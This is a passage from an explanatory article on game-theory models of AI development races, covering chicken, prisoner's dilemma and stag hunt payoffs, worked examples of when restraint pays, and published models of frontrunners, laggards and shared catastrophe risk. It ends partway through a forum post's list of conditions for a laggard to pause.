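# Chicken-style models of AI races: which side restrains, mixed strategies and brinkmanship

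## The game of chicken and its three equilibria

Chicken is a game-theory model of a contest in which each side wants the other to give way, and the worst result for both comes when neither does. Political scientists have used it to study nuclear crises, and biologists have used it to study fights between animals. Some researchers now apply it to AI developers, assuming that each would rather race if its rival holds back, but would rather hold back if its rival races. The game has three stable outcomes, or equilibria, in which the first side yields, the second side yields, or both choose at random. Who gives way, and how often neither side does, depends on which equilibrium comes about.

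### Two drivers

The game is named after a dare that Bertrand Russell described in *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*. Two drivers speed towards each other along a straight road, each keeping one pair of wheels on the centre line. Whoever swerves first earns the other's contempt and a shout of "Chicken!" Russell was writing about the nuclear policy of the 1950s, which the US secretary of state John Foster Dulles called brinkmanship. He blamed both governments for playing, and expected that one day neither would be able to bear the loss of face from backing down. The economist Thomas Schelling took up the comparison in the 1960s with a more detached interest in how a government might use the shared danger to its advantage.

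In game theory, the two drivers are called *players*. Each chooses whether to swerve or drive straight without knowing the other's choice, so there are four possible outcomes. A player's *payoff* from an outcome is a number for how much the player values it, taking into account everything the player cares about, including pride and survival.

A player's *best reply* is the choice with the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the other driver goes straight, the best reply is to swerve, because humiliation is better than a crash. If the other driver swerves, the best reply is to go straight. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices in which each is a best reply to the other, so neither player gains by changing alone. Osborne's textbook chapter *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (2004) treats it as a steady state in which players know from experience how the others behave and have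 no wish to behave differently.

The game has two *asymmetric equilibria*, in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves. Both drivers swerving is not an equilibrium, because either could have won by going straight. Both going straight is not one either, because each would have done better by swerving.

In models of an AI race, the counterpart of driving straight is to *race*, which means developing at full speed, and the counterpart of swerving is to *restrain*, which means holding back for safety. Four letters stand for one side's payoffs:

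| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This side restrains | R | S |
| This side races | T | P |

The letters come from the literature on cooperation. T is the temptation to exploit a cooperative partner, R is the reward for mutual cooperation, S is the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating alone, and P is the punishment when nobody cooperates.

### Three payoff orders

A game is chicken when T > R > S > P. Other orderings of these payoffs give other games, two of which matter here because people often treat an arms race or a technology race as one of them.

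The first is the prisoner's dilemma. As *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* retells it, the police question two suspects in a bank robbery and offer each a deal separately. Each does better by taking the deal whatever the other does, so both take it and end up worse off than if they had both kept quiet. The other is the stag hunt, which *Evolutionary Markovian Strategies in 2 x 2 Spatial Games* traces to the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can go after a rabbit alone, but a hunter who waits for the stag without help will probably go hungry. The payoff orders below follow the list in *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025).

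| Game | Payoff order | Best reply to a rival who restrains | Best reply to a rival who races | Equilibria without chance | What each side fears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Race | Restrain | One races and the other restrains (two versions) | That neither will yield |
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Race | Race | Both race | Restraining alone |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Restrain | Race | Both restrain, or both race | Restraining alone |

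Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma differ only in the order of the two lowest payoffs. Because of this difference, a side that expects its rival to race should race too in a prisoner's dilemma but restrain itself in chicken.

*Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* names two payoff differences. Greed is T minus R, the extra gain from exploiting a rival who restrains. Fear is P minus S, the extra loss from restraining alone instead of racing too. Both are positive in the prisoner's dilemma, and only fear is positive in the stag hunt. In chicken only greed is positive, and *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (2009) attributes the dilemma entirely to it. Drivers in a game of chicken also fear a crash, but that is a different kind of fear, which makes them swerve. Convincing a stag hunter that the other will cooperate therefore leads the hunter to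 cooperate, but convincing a driver that the other will swerve gives the driver a reason to go straight.

### Hawks and doves

Biologists arrived at the same game by studying animal fights. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, asked why animals of one species so rarely fight to kill. Male snakes of many species, for example, wrestle without using their fangs. The accepted explanation was that such restraint protects the species. Maynard Smith and Price thought it might benefit the individual animal, and tested the idea in a computer simulation of five fighting strategies, with 2,000 contests for each pairing.

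Two of the five strategies were "Hawk", which always fights dangerously, and "Mouse", which retreats as soon as the opponent fights dangerously. Against a Hawk, a Mouse gained an average of 19.5 points and another Hawk lost an average of 19.5. Against a Mouse, a Hawk averaged 80 points and another Mouse averaged 29. These four payoffs, taken alone, have the same ranking as the payoffs in chicken. Hawks could not take over the population, because a Mouse does better than a Hawk when the others are Hawks. With all five strategies included, the stable one was "Retaliator", which fights dangerously only in response to an attack.

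*The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) reduces the contest to two strategies. A hawk escalates until it is injured or its opponent retreats. A dove displays, and retreats if its opponent escalates. To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose that winning the prize adds 4 to a player's payoff and an injury subtracts 10. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of the prize and an even chance of injury, so each can expect (4 − 10)/2, or −3. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 4 and the dove gets 0. When two doves meet, each has an even chance of winning the prize without a fight, so each can expect 2.

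| Payoff to this side | Rival plays dove | Rival plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| This side plays dove | R = 2 | S = 0 |
| This side plays hawk | T = 4 | P = −3 |

This game is chicken only because an injury lowers a player's payoff by more than the prize raises it. If an injury lowered the payoff by 2 instead of 10, two hawks could expect 1 each, which is better than the 0 a dove gets by retreating, so hawk would be the best reply to both hawk and dove. The contest would then be a prisoner's dilemma, as Yee also points out in *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games* (2003). Whether an AI race is chicken depends on a similar comparison of S with P.

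In the asymmetric equilibria, one side plays hawk and the other plays dove, and either side can be the hawk. In the table, the best reply to hawk is dove, which yields 0 rather than −3, and the best reply to dove is hawk, which yields 4 rather than 2.

The third equilibrium needs one more idea. A *mixed strategy* is a choice made at random with set probabilities, for instance hawk four times in ten. A player who faces such a rival compares *expected payoffs*, which means multiplying each possible payoff by its probability and adding up the results. Let q be the probability that the rival plays hawk. The expected payoffs are then:

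- for hawk, q × (−3) + (1 − q) × 4 = 4 − 7q
- for dove, q × 0 + (1 − q) × 2 = 2 − 2q

Hawk and dove have the same expected payoff when 4 − 7q = 2 − 2q, which gives q = 0.4. Hawk does better when q is below 0.4, and dove does better when it is above. At exactly 0.4 the player is indifferent between the two, and so is willing to choose at random. The game is symmetric, so if both sides play hawk with probability 0.4, neither can gain by changing strategy, which makes this the *mixed equilibrium*.

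The same steps work with letters in place of numbers. Hawk pays qP + (1 − q)T and dove pays qS + (1 − q)R. Setting the two equal, which is the *indifference condition*, gives (1 − q)(T − R) = q(S − P), and therefore

q = (T − R) / ((T − R) + (S − P)).

T minus R is what a player gains by playing hawk against a dove, here 2. S minus P is what a player saves by playing dove against a hawk, here 3. The result is again 2/(2 + 3), or 2/5. Maynard Smith and Parker get the same result with a shortcut that works for their version of the game, dividing the value of the prize by the cost of injury (4/10).

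Since the two sides choose independently, both play hawk 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of the time. Both play dove 36% of the time, and in the remaining 48% one yields to the other. Each side's expected payoff is 1.2, compared with 2 if both always played dove, and the difference is entirely due to the fights that occur when both play hawk.

The order of the payoffs determines the asymmetric equilibria, but the mixed equilibrium also depends on the size of the payoffs. An exercise in Osborne's chapter describes a hawk-dove game with payoffs T = 6, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0. These are in the same order as in chicken, but the formula now gives a probability of 0.75 that a player is aggressive, so two such players would clash in more than half of their meetings.

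The indifference condition only describes a pattern of behaviour that no player has a reason to leave. Osborne warns that players do not choose their probabilities in order to keep each other indifferent. The 0.4 may be how often a single player plays hawk, or the share of hawks in a population from which opponents are drawn at random. The formula for the rival's probability contains only one's own payoffs, so the mixed equilibrium has some odd *comparative statics*, meaning the ways it shifts when one number in the model changes.

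### Why the payoffs do not settle who yields

Game theorists call the process that decides among several equilibria *equilibrium selection*. In chicken, the payoffs alone don't determine which equilibrium the players reach. The two asymmetric equilibria are mirror images, and each side prefers the one in which the other yields. If both act on that preference, both play hawk and get −3. The mixed equilibrium treats the sides alike, but they have little reason to follow it, because a player who expects the rival to play hawk 40% of the time does equally well by always or never playing hawk.

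Sasidevan and Sinha (2015), in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*, would eliminate the problem. They argue that two equally rational players in identical positions know they will arrive at the same strategy, so each should pick the strategy that does best when both use it. With a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 10, that strategy is dove. The game theorist Ken Binmore had objected that earlier arguments of this kind turn two separate decisions into a collective one. His objection has force here too, because a player who believed the rival was about to play dove could get 4 instead of 2 by playing hawk, and nothing in a game played once would deter that.

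Biologists choose among equilibria by testing for evolutionary stability. A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if, once a whole population has adopted it, no rare mutant with a different strategy can do better. An all-hawk population fails this test because a rare dove gets 0 while the hawks get −3, and an all-dove population fails because a rare hawk gets 4 while the doves get 2. Only the mix with 40% hawks passes. This supports the mixed equilibrium as long as the contestants cannot tell their positions apart.

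Suppose that they can. One animal arrived first, both know it, and every animal follows the rule "hawk if owner, dove if intruder". An animal that is the owner half the time averages a payoff of 2. A mutant would average only 0.5 by always playing hawk and 1 by always playing dove, so the rule is stable. The opposite rule, under which owners give way to intruders, is stable by the same arithmetic. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that when animals can base their choices on roles, the two asymmetric equilibria are stable and the mixed one is not.

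The difference between the roles need not involve strength or the value of the prize. In *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* (1989), a short look back at this work, Maynard Smith compares settling a contest by such a difference to animals tossing a coin to decide the winner. Maynard Smith and Parker found that even when one contestant is stronger or has more to gain, there is sometimes a "paradoxical" equilibrium in which that contestant retreats, though they doubted that it would often arise in nature.

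A convention of this kind requires both sides to agree about who holds which role. Yee recounts an experiment on swallowtail butterflies, whose males hold hilltops and wait there for females. Intruders normally leave after a brief contest. The biologist Larry Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days, keeping each in a dark room on the other's days, until both behaved as owners. When he released them together, they fought for many minutes and injured each other seriously. A virus killed Gilbert's butterflies before he had finished, and he never published the study, so it is weak evidence about butterflies, but it is a good illustration of two sides that each expect the other to yield.

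## When an AI race has the payoffs of chicken

An AI race is a game of chicken when two conditions hold. Racing must be worth the risk if the rival restrains (T > R) but not if the rival is already racing (S > P). The second condition is harder to meet. A developer whose rival is racing is in danger whatever it does, so it gains from restraint only if its own project would add a good deal to that danger. In most published models of AI races, a second racer adds little or no risk, and those models are prisoner's dilemmas or stag hunts.

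### A worked example

Suppose two developers each decide whether to race to build a very powerful AI system. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any published model.

- Winning the race with a safe system is worth 1. Losing to a safe winner is worth 0.
- If both sides restrain, neither builds the system and each gets 0.
- Each racing project fails with probability p, independently of the other. Any failure is a *shared disaster*, a catastrophe that harms both sides, including a side that restrained. It costs each of them 9.
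- If both race and neither project fails, each side wins half the time.

With p at 8%, the four payoffs are:

- T, racing alone: 0.92 × 1 − 0.08 × 9 = 0.20
- R, both restraining: 0
- S, restraining while the rival races: −0.08 × 9 = −0.72
- P, both racing: 0.8464 × 0.5 − 0.1536 × 9 = −0.96

The 0.8464 in the last line is 0.92 × 0.92, the chance that both projects are safe, and 0.1536 is the chance that at least one fails. The payoffs are ordered T > R > S > P, so the game is chicken.

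A developer gains 0.20 by racing if its rival restrains. If the rival races, the developer loses 0.72 on average even if it restrains, and joining in would raise the chance of disaster from 8% to about 15.4%. The extra risk would lower its expected payoff by another 0.66, while the chance of winning would add only 0.42. Restraining is therefore better by 0.24, even though it means giving up any chance of the prize.

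### How much risk makes it chicken

The same steps work for any risk p and any disaster cost D. Racing alone pays (1 − p) − pD, which is better than the 0 from a joint pause when

p < 1/(1 + D).

Against a rival that is racing, the advantage of restraint is

S − P = (1 − p) × (pD − (1 − p)/2),

which is positive when

p > 1/(1 + 2D).

The game is chicken between these two limits, which are 5.3% and 10% when D = 9. Above 10%, each side does best to restrain whatever the other does, and below 5.3% each does best to race. Between about 2.7% and 5.3%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Below 2.7%, there is no dilemma because both sides prefer racing together to pausing together.

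The band is fairly narrow. Its upper limit is less than twice its lower limit, however bad a disaster would be. The band runs from about 0.5% to 1% if disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good, and from 33% to 50% if disaster is only as bad as winning is good. Nobody can measure the risk from a future AI system that finely. A developer acts on its own estimate, and two careful people could easily put the same race on different sides of a limit.

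### Three ways out of chicken

Small changes to the assumptions produce different games, even with the risk still at 8%.

| Assumption | T | R | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.20 | 0 | −0.72 | −0.96 | Chicken |
| Both projects have the same flaw, so they fail together or not at all | 0.20 | 0 | −0.72 | −0.26 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A rival's safe win costs 1 instead of 0 | 0.20 | 0 | −1.64 | −1.38 | Prisoner's dilemma |
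| A joint pause is worth 0.5 instead of 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.72 | −0.96 | Restraining is always best |

The second row drops the assumption that the two projects fail independently. Developers who train their systems in similar ways may make the same mistake. If one project would fail only when the other would too, a second racer adds no risk, so holding back when the other side races does not improve safety. Partial overlap can also be enough to end the game of chicken. If one racer creates an 8% risk, the second must add at least 4.8 percentage points for the game to remain chicken, which is about two thirds of what it adds when failures are independent.

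The third row changes how much each side minds losing. Call the cost of a rival's safe win L, measured on the scale where one's own win is worth 1. Racing against a racing rival now has a second purpose, which is to prevent that loss, so the risk has to be higher before restraint is the better reply. The lower limit of the band rises to (1 + L)/(1 + 2D − L). The upper limit stays at 1/(1 + D), because it concerns a rival that restrains and so cannot win. The two limits meet, and the band vanishes, when

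L = D/(D + 2).

With D = 9 this is 0.82. At a risk of exactly 8%, the game stops being chicken sooner, at about 0.48. The formula always gives a number below 1, so if a rival's win is as bad as one's own win is good, the race cannot be chicken, however bad the disaster would be. A race between two companies in one country, where losing means lower profits, is therefore more likely to be chicken than a race between two hostile states. The 2022 paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states deciding when to deploy a risky technology, has a similar result. When the competitors are only moderately adversarial, the state that is behind does not use the technology unless it catches up.

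The fourth row concerns the outcome of a joint pause. In the worked example, nobody gets the prize if both sides pause. If a pause only postpones the race until the system can be built safely, and each side then has an even chance of winning, a joint pause is worth 0.5 and neither side gains by racing while the other pauses. With D = 9, the game is not chicken at any level of risk if a joint pause is worth more than 0.47.

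### When a second racer adds no risk

An August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, disputes the view that rivals are bound to race. Hunter Ash, who holds that view, had argued that deterrence could not work unless the chance of AI catastrophe was well above 50%. In the post's model, winning is as good as losing is bad, each side has an even chance of winning if both race, and the winner loses control of its system with probability p. The post assumes that only the winner's system can cause a disaster, because the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could defeat any later one or stop anyone from building it.

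If a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a disaster −D, the payoffs are:

- T = (1 − p) − pD
- R = 0
- S = −(1 − p) − pD
- P = −pD, because the chances of winning and losing cancel

The disaster term is the same in S and P because everyone's fate depends on one system whether one side races or both do. P − S is therefore 1 − p, which is positive unless disaster is certain. This makes racing the better reply to a rival that races, which rules out chicken. When p is below 1/(1 + D), T is above R and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above that point, it is a stag hunt. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the switch comes at 10%. The post's objection to Ash therefore holds within the model, because both sides could keep to a joint pause at a risk far below 50%.

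Making defeat less painful would not turn this model into chicken. If the payoff for losing is −L instead of −1, P − S becomes (1 − p)(1 + L)/2, which is still positive when L is 0. In a reply to a reader, the post's author considers dropping the assumption that only the winner's system matters, and notes that restraint could then be the best choice at high levels of risk. That change alone does not produce chicken either. With independent failures, D = 9 and a payoff of −1 for losing, the game is a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of 10%, a stag hunt between 10% and 11.1%, and a game in which restraint is always best above 11.1%. The post's assumptions about how bad defeat is and whose system matters each rule out chicken, so both would have to change.

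A model from the research organisation RAND gets to the same pair of games by a different route. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. The first country to get there receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. The payoffs are:

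| | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| This country at baseline | R = 0.5A + 0.5B | S = xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| This country accelerates | T = (1 − x)A + xB − c | P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Accelerating improves a country's prospects by (0.5 − x)(A − B), whatever the other does. If that gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is a stag hunt, in which both staying at baseline and both accelerating are equilibria. For example, if A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma when c = 1 (T = 7, R = 6, P = 5, S = 3) and a stag hunt when c = 3 (R = 6, T = 5, P = 3, S = 1).

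Abraham and colleagues justify the shared cost by assuming that faster development increases risks for everyone, such as misuse of the technology to make weapons, loss of control over it, and conflict between great powers. But both countries bear the same cost c whether one accelerates or both do, so a country whose rival has accelerated can't reduce that cost by holding back.

Suppose instead that the cost is higher when both countries accelerate than when only one does. The game becomes chicken if the gain from accelerating is larger than the cost the first country creates but smaller than the cost the second adds. In the numerical illustration, where the gain is 2 and the first country creates a cost of 1, the second would have to add more than 2. This condition is stricter than the one in the worked example, where two equal risks are enough because a lone racer competes for the whole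 prize and a second racer for only half of it. In the RAND model, the second country to accelerate gains as much as the first.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, gives the clearest reason why a second racer might add nothing to the risk. He starts from the fear among physicists in the 1940s that an atomic explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. The laws of nature either allowed this or did not, but the physicists did not know which. His model likewise has a single danger threshold that nobody knows in advance. Each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make a developer stronger in the contest that follows, but if any developer goes past the threshold, everyone suffers the catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe therefore depends only on the most reckless developer.

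A developer that is more careful than its most reckless rival therefore gives up strength without making anyone safer, and would do better to be equally reckless. Polborn shows that in any equilibrium where developers don't randomize, all of them are equally reckless, even if some care much less about winning. If two developers each choose between one safe setting and one risky one, his model becomes a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, and the risk is again the same whether one developer chooses the risky setting (S) or both do (P).

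The danger can be large even when the prize is small. In Polborn's example, two developers value winning at a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe. If a developer twice as strong as its rival would win about 89% of the time, the least dangerous equilibrium carries a 6.7% chance of catastrophe. If the contest favours the stronger side far more heavily, that chance rises to about 42%. Adding a third developer lowers the danger slightly, because a small gain in strength is then less likely to decide the contest, and a third developer that is just as reckless as the others adds no risk of its own. If failures were independent, each extra developer would add another chance of catastrophe.

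Other recent work also leaves out the risk that a second racer adds. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make the danger depend only on the most capable system in existence, so a follower that is catching up adds none. In the laboratory race from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development endangered only the participant who chose it, so there was no shared disaster for a second racer to make more likely.

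### When losing is as bad as disaster

Restraint also loses its appeal when the side that restrains expects a terrible result anyway. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine the argument that the United States must build superintelligence before China does. They accept, for the sake of argument, its premises that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. They argue that these premises make the race a *trust dilemma*, another name for a stag hunt.

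The states prefer a joint pause even to winning (R > T), because a state that raced alone would still face three dangers. Its rivals might attack before it finished. It might lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat the armies of great powers. And if it kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have so much power at home that democracy might not survive. The states race against a racing rival (P > S) because a state at the mercy of its enemy is already in what it regards as the worst case.

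One of their examples shows how much depends on that last judgement. The United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if the United States holds back. It regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as losing control, so it builds. In the terms of the worked example, L is as large as D, but chicken requires L to be smaller than the value of winning.

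The numbers in Katzke and Futerman's payoff table do not match the stag hunt they describe. As printed, a state whose rival defects gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, which would make cooperation the best choice in every case. Swapping the payoffs for the two outcomes in which only one state defects gives a stag hunt, with R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) goes further in the same direction and gets a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a country's payoff is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, with no term for a disaster. The paper's reason is that domination by a more capable opponent is an immediate threat, while the danger from misaligned AI lies in the future. A government might well think this way, but a model with that payoff assumes that the government ignores shared disaster, so it cannot test whether fear of disaster would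 restrain one.

Two other papers start from the prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents it as the view of those who favour racing, then disputes the payoffs. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a one-shot version in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although both economies would grow faster if they cooperated.

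### When nobody can pause

The finance researcher David Tan reaches the bleakest result. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, looks at the last stage of a race, when two players are ready to deploy AGI and the game ends as soon as one does. The leader pays a deployment cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the leader collects its value V, less whatever share goes to the follower. Otherwise both players suffer a ruin of D. If the follower's share is zero, which Tan thinks is roughly right for AGI, the payoffs are:

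- leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: −(1 − π)D

The ruin term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better whenever πV is larger than I, however large D is. Suppose that V is 0.5, I is 0.05, D is 9 and the chance of safety is 92%. Leading then has a payoff of −0.31 and following has a payoff of −0.72, so each player would hurry to deploy a system even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region" and shows that it widens as D grows. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a comparable region in a model where firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Once the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

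The cancellation follows from which payoffs Tan compares. Leading corresponds to T and following to S, and the cost of disaster also drops out of T − S in the worked example, leaving 0.92 whatever D is. Chicken depends on two other comparisons, T with R and S with P. Tan's game has no R, because one player or the other is bound to deploy, and no P, because the first deployment ends the game. He assumes someone will deploy because the race is already under way, so each player has to take the rival's acceleration as given. He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a side that holds its fire survives, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. If AI developers could also hold back together, the fear of disaster would again affect their choices. Tan's result therefore applies to developers who are sure their rival is about to deploy, but it gives little guidance about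 those who think the rival might still wait.

The model also shows how fear of disaster can speed up a race. If a player believes that its own system has a 94% chance of being safe and its rival's only 92%, deploying first adds 9 × 0.02, or 0.18, to its payoff, because doing so keeps the riskier system from being deployed. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It exists only if the first deployment replaces the rival's project. If the rival continues anyway, the supposedly safer developer has added its own system's risk to the rival's.

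### Which dangers a second racer adds

Few papers on AI races mention chicken by that name or its other names, hawk-dove and snowdrift. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, does, but it classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and reserves chicken for brinkmanship. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, do find conditions under which one state pauses and the other races, which they call "subversion".

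Economists call two sides' actions *strategic substitutes* if more of the action by one side makes the other want less of it, and *strategic complements* if it makes the other want more. This general distinction separates chicken from most of these models. In the worked example, racing is a substitute because a developer gains 0.20 by racing when the rival restrains and loses 0.24 by racing when the rival races. In the LessWrong, RAND, Polborn and Katzke-Futerman models, it is a complement because a rival's decision to race always strengthens the case for racing. That result follows from the models' assumptions about risk and how bad losing would be, and none of these models tests whether it is true of AI.

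The assumption that a second racer adds danger is more plausible for some dangers than for others. If the danger is a flaw in the training methods that every developer uses, one racer may be enough to bring it about, as in Polborn's model. A second powerful system does add to the risk of misuse, because criminals can steal or exploit it too, and it has its own weaknesses. It also adds to the risk of accidents caused by one company's carelessness. But Katzke and Futerman argue that a state is less likely to attack a rival's project if it believes it can still win the race itself, so a second racer could make war less likely. The case for chicken is therefore strongest when the developers mainly fear separate accidents and misuse, and when none of them would regard a rival's success as a catastrophe in itself.

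## Equilibria in which one side races and the other restrains

One side may race while the other restrains for two different reasons. If both sides have the payoffs of chicken, either could yield, and which one does depends on something other than the order of the payoffs, such as what each expects the other to do. If the sides are unequal enough, there may be only one equilibrium, because one side has the same best choice whatever its rival does. In that case, expectations can't change who yields. Researchers who study unequal races disagree about whether the frontrunner or the laggard yields.

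### When inequality leaves one equilibrium

In the worked example, each developer's project fails with a probability of 8%, and each has an even chance of winning if both race and neither project fails. Suppose instead that one developer is ahead. Its lead improves its prospects in a joint race but doesn't change its payoff from racing alone (0.20) or from restraining while the rival races (−0.72). If the frontrunner would win 60% of joint races in which neither project fails, a joint race is worth −0.87 to it and −1.04 to the laggard. Both payoffs are below −0.72, so each developer would still rather restrain than race if the other is racing, and the game is still chicken.

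If the frontrunner would win a joint race 85% of the time, that race is worth −0.66 to it, compared with −0.72 if it restrains while the laggard races. The frontrunner then races whatever the laggard does, and the laggard's best reply is to restrain. This outcome holds once the frontrunner's chance of winning passes about 78%.

Unequal risks can have the same effect. In the worked example, a developer whose own risk is below 5.3% races whatever its rival does. A developer with a 5% risk will therefore race against one with an 8% risk, and the riskier developer will yield.

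### A frontrunner that restrains

Roussel and colleagues reach the opposite result for a frontrunner with a large lead. In their model, two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state that pauses halts for a time to make its system as safe as possible, but it can still win. Four quantities determine what the states do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the size of the frontrunner's lead. It is 0 when the states are level.
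- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W.
- The disaster cost, C, is what both states lose if the winner loses control of its system. It can be larger than 1.
- The uncertainty, σ, determines how far luck can overcome a lead.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), which is about 4.5 when σ is 0.1. But if it wins, it faces a 15% risk of disaster that a winner that paused would avoid.

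Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest, which covered more than 2,700, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Those answers concern advanced AI in general, so they are weak evidence about how much danger racing adds.

Each state has two thresholds for C, which makes four in all. It pauses against a pausing rival if C is above the first, and pauses against a racing rival if C is above the second. Write B for 0.15/σ and v for the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. The thresholds are:

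- against a pausing rival, (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × v − 1
- against a racing rival, (0.85W/0.15) × (e^B − 1) × v − 1

The frontrunner already has a good chance of winning, so speed adds little to its prospects and its v is small. The laggard's v is large, so the frontrunner is willing to pause over a less severe disaster than the laggard is.

The thresholds divide the possible races into four "worlds". In "Preemption", both states race, and in "Safe Harmony", both pause. "Trust" is a stag hunt. In "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

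To see how Subversion works, suppose W = 1, σ = 0.1, and the frontrunner would win 90% of the time if both states made the same choice. The formulas give Preemption if C is below about 1, Subversion if it is between 1 and 3.7, and Safe Harmony if it is higher. For C = 2, the payoffs are as follows, with the frontrunner's first.

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner pauses | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.57, 0.18 |
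| Frontrunner races | 0.54, −0.27 | 0.47, −0.22 |

The laggard does better by racing whether the frontrunner pauses (0.18 against 0.10) or races (−0.22 against −0.27), and the frontrunner does better by pausing whatever the laggard does. If the frontrunner pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10% to 33%. The frontrunner could push that back down to 10% by racing too, but the risk of disaster would then be 15%. It prefers to pause, which leaves it a 67% chance of a safe win and a 5% risk of disaster (the laggard's 33% chance of winning multiplied by 15%).

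At these values of W and σ, Subversion requires a frontrunner that would win at least 79% of the time on equal terms. If the states are level, they race when C is below 1.6, face a stag hunt when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and pause when it is higher. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the 8.9 threshold to 2.2, because the extra speed from racing matters less when luck matters more. A smaller winner's advantage also favours pausing, because losing is then less bad. σ is better understood as luck in who builds superintelligence first. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether anyone can build it at all, but in their formulas one of the two states always wins.

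These formulas never produce a true game of chicken. Whenever a state would race against a pausing rival, it would also race against a racing one, because a pausing state is less likely to win when its rival races. Subversion therefore has no counterpart in which the frontrunner races and the laggard pauses. The result differs from the worked example because a side that restrains there gives up the prize, while the frontrunner in this model can pause and still be the likely winner.

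In one of the equilibria that Fudenberg and Koh find, the leader also holds back temporarily while its rival races. In their model, danger arises when the most advanced system gets ahead of a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research progresses. The leader may race some way past the threshold, but then pauses until the threshold or the follower catches up. Once the firms are level and the threshold has caught up with them, both advance only as fast as the threshold rises.

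Whether the leader pauses depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. In one numerical example, the same parameters also allow an equilibrium in which both firms always race. Against a follower that will always race, the leader gets 0.3396 if it waits for the follower to draw level and then resumes, and slightly more, 0.3448, if it races from the start. If the leader expects the follower to slow down as well, waiting is the better choice.

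### Whether the laggard gambles or yields

How a laggard behaves depends partly on how much it fears the leader. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard close behind a bitter rival is willing to cut corners and deploy a risky technology to try to gain an advantage. If it catches up, it has less reason to gamble, so the shared risk falls. If the rivalry is moderate, or the laggard is not very capable, it waits. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also finds that rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, and may neglect safety to win when they learn that they are close. The laboratory result in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also links falling behind to unsafe choices.

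Roussel and colleagues' formulas imply the opposite for a laggard that is far behind. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the disaster cost needed to make the laggard pause against a pausing frontrunner rises from 1.6 when the two are level towards 4.2 as the gap widens. The threshold rises because the laggard runs the 15% risk only if it wins. A state with a 1% chance of winning can raise that chance to about 4% by racing, so the danger it creates is small. If racing were dangerous even for a state that lost, for example because of accidents during development, a distant laggard would have much less reason to race.

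A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Pause from behind losing heroically*, argues that a laggard should yield even if the leader has promised nothing in return. Its argument needs four conditions:

- The laggard cannot reach superintelligence first while both sides keep their present speed.
- The leader will not become so cautious that the laggard can overtake it.
- The laggard would rather live under the leader's control than see an AI take over.
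- The first side past some level of capability gains control of the world, so coming second has no value.

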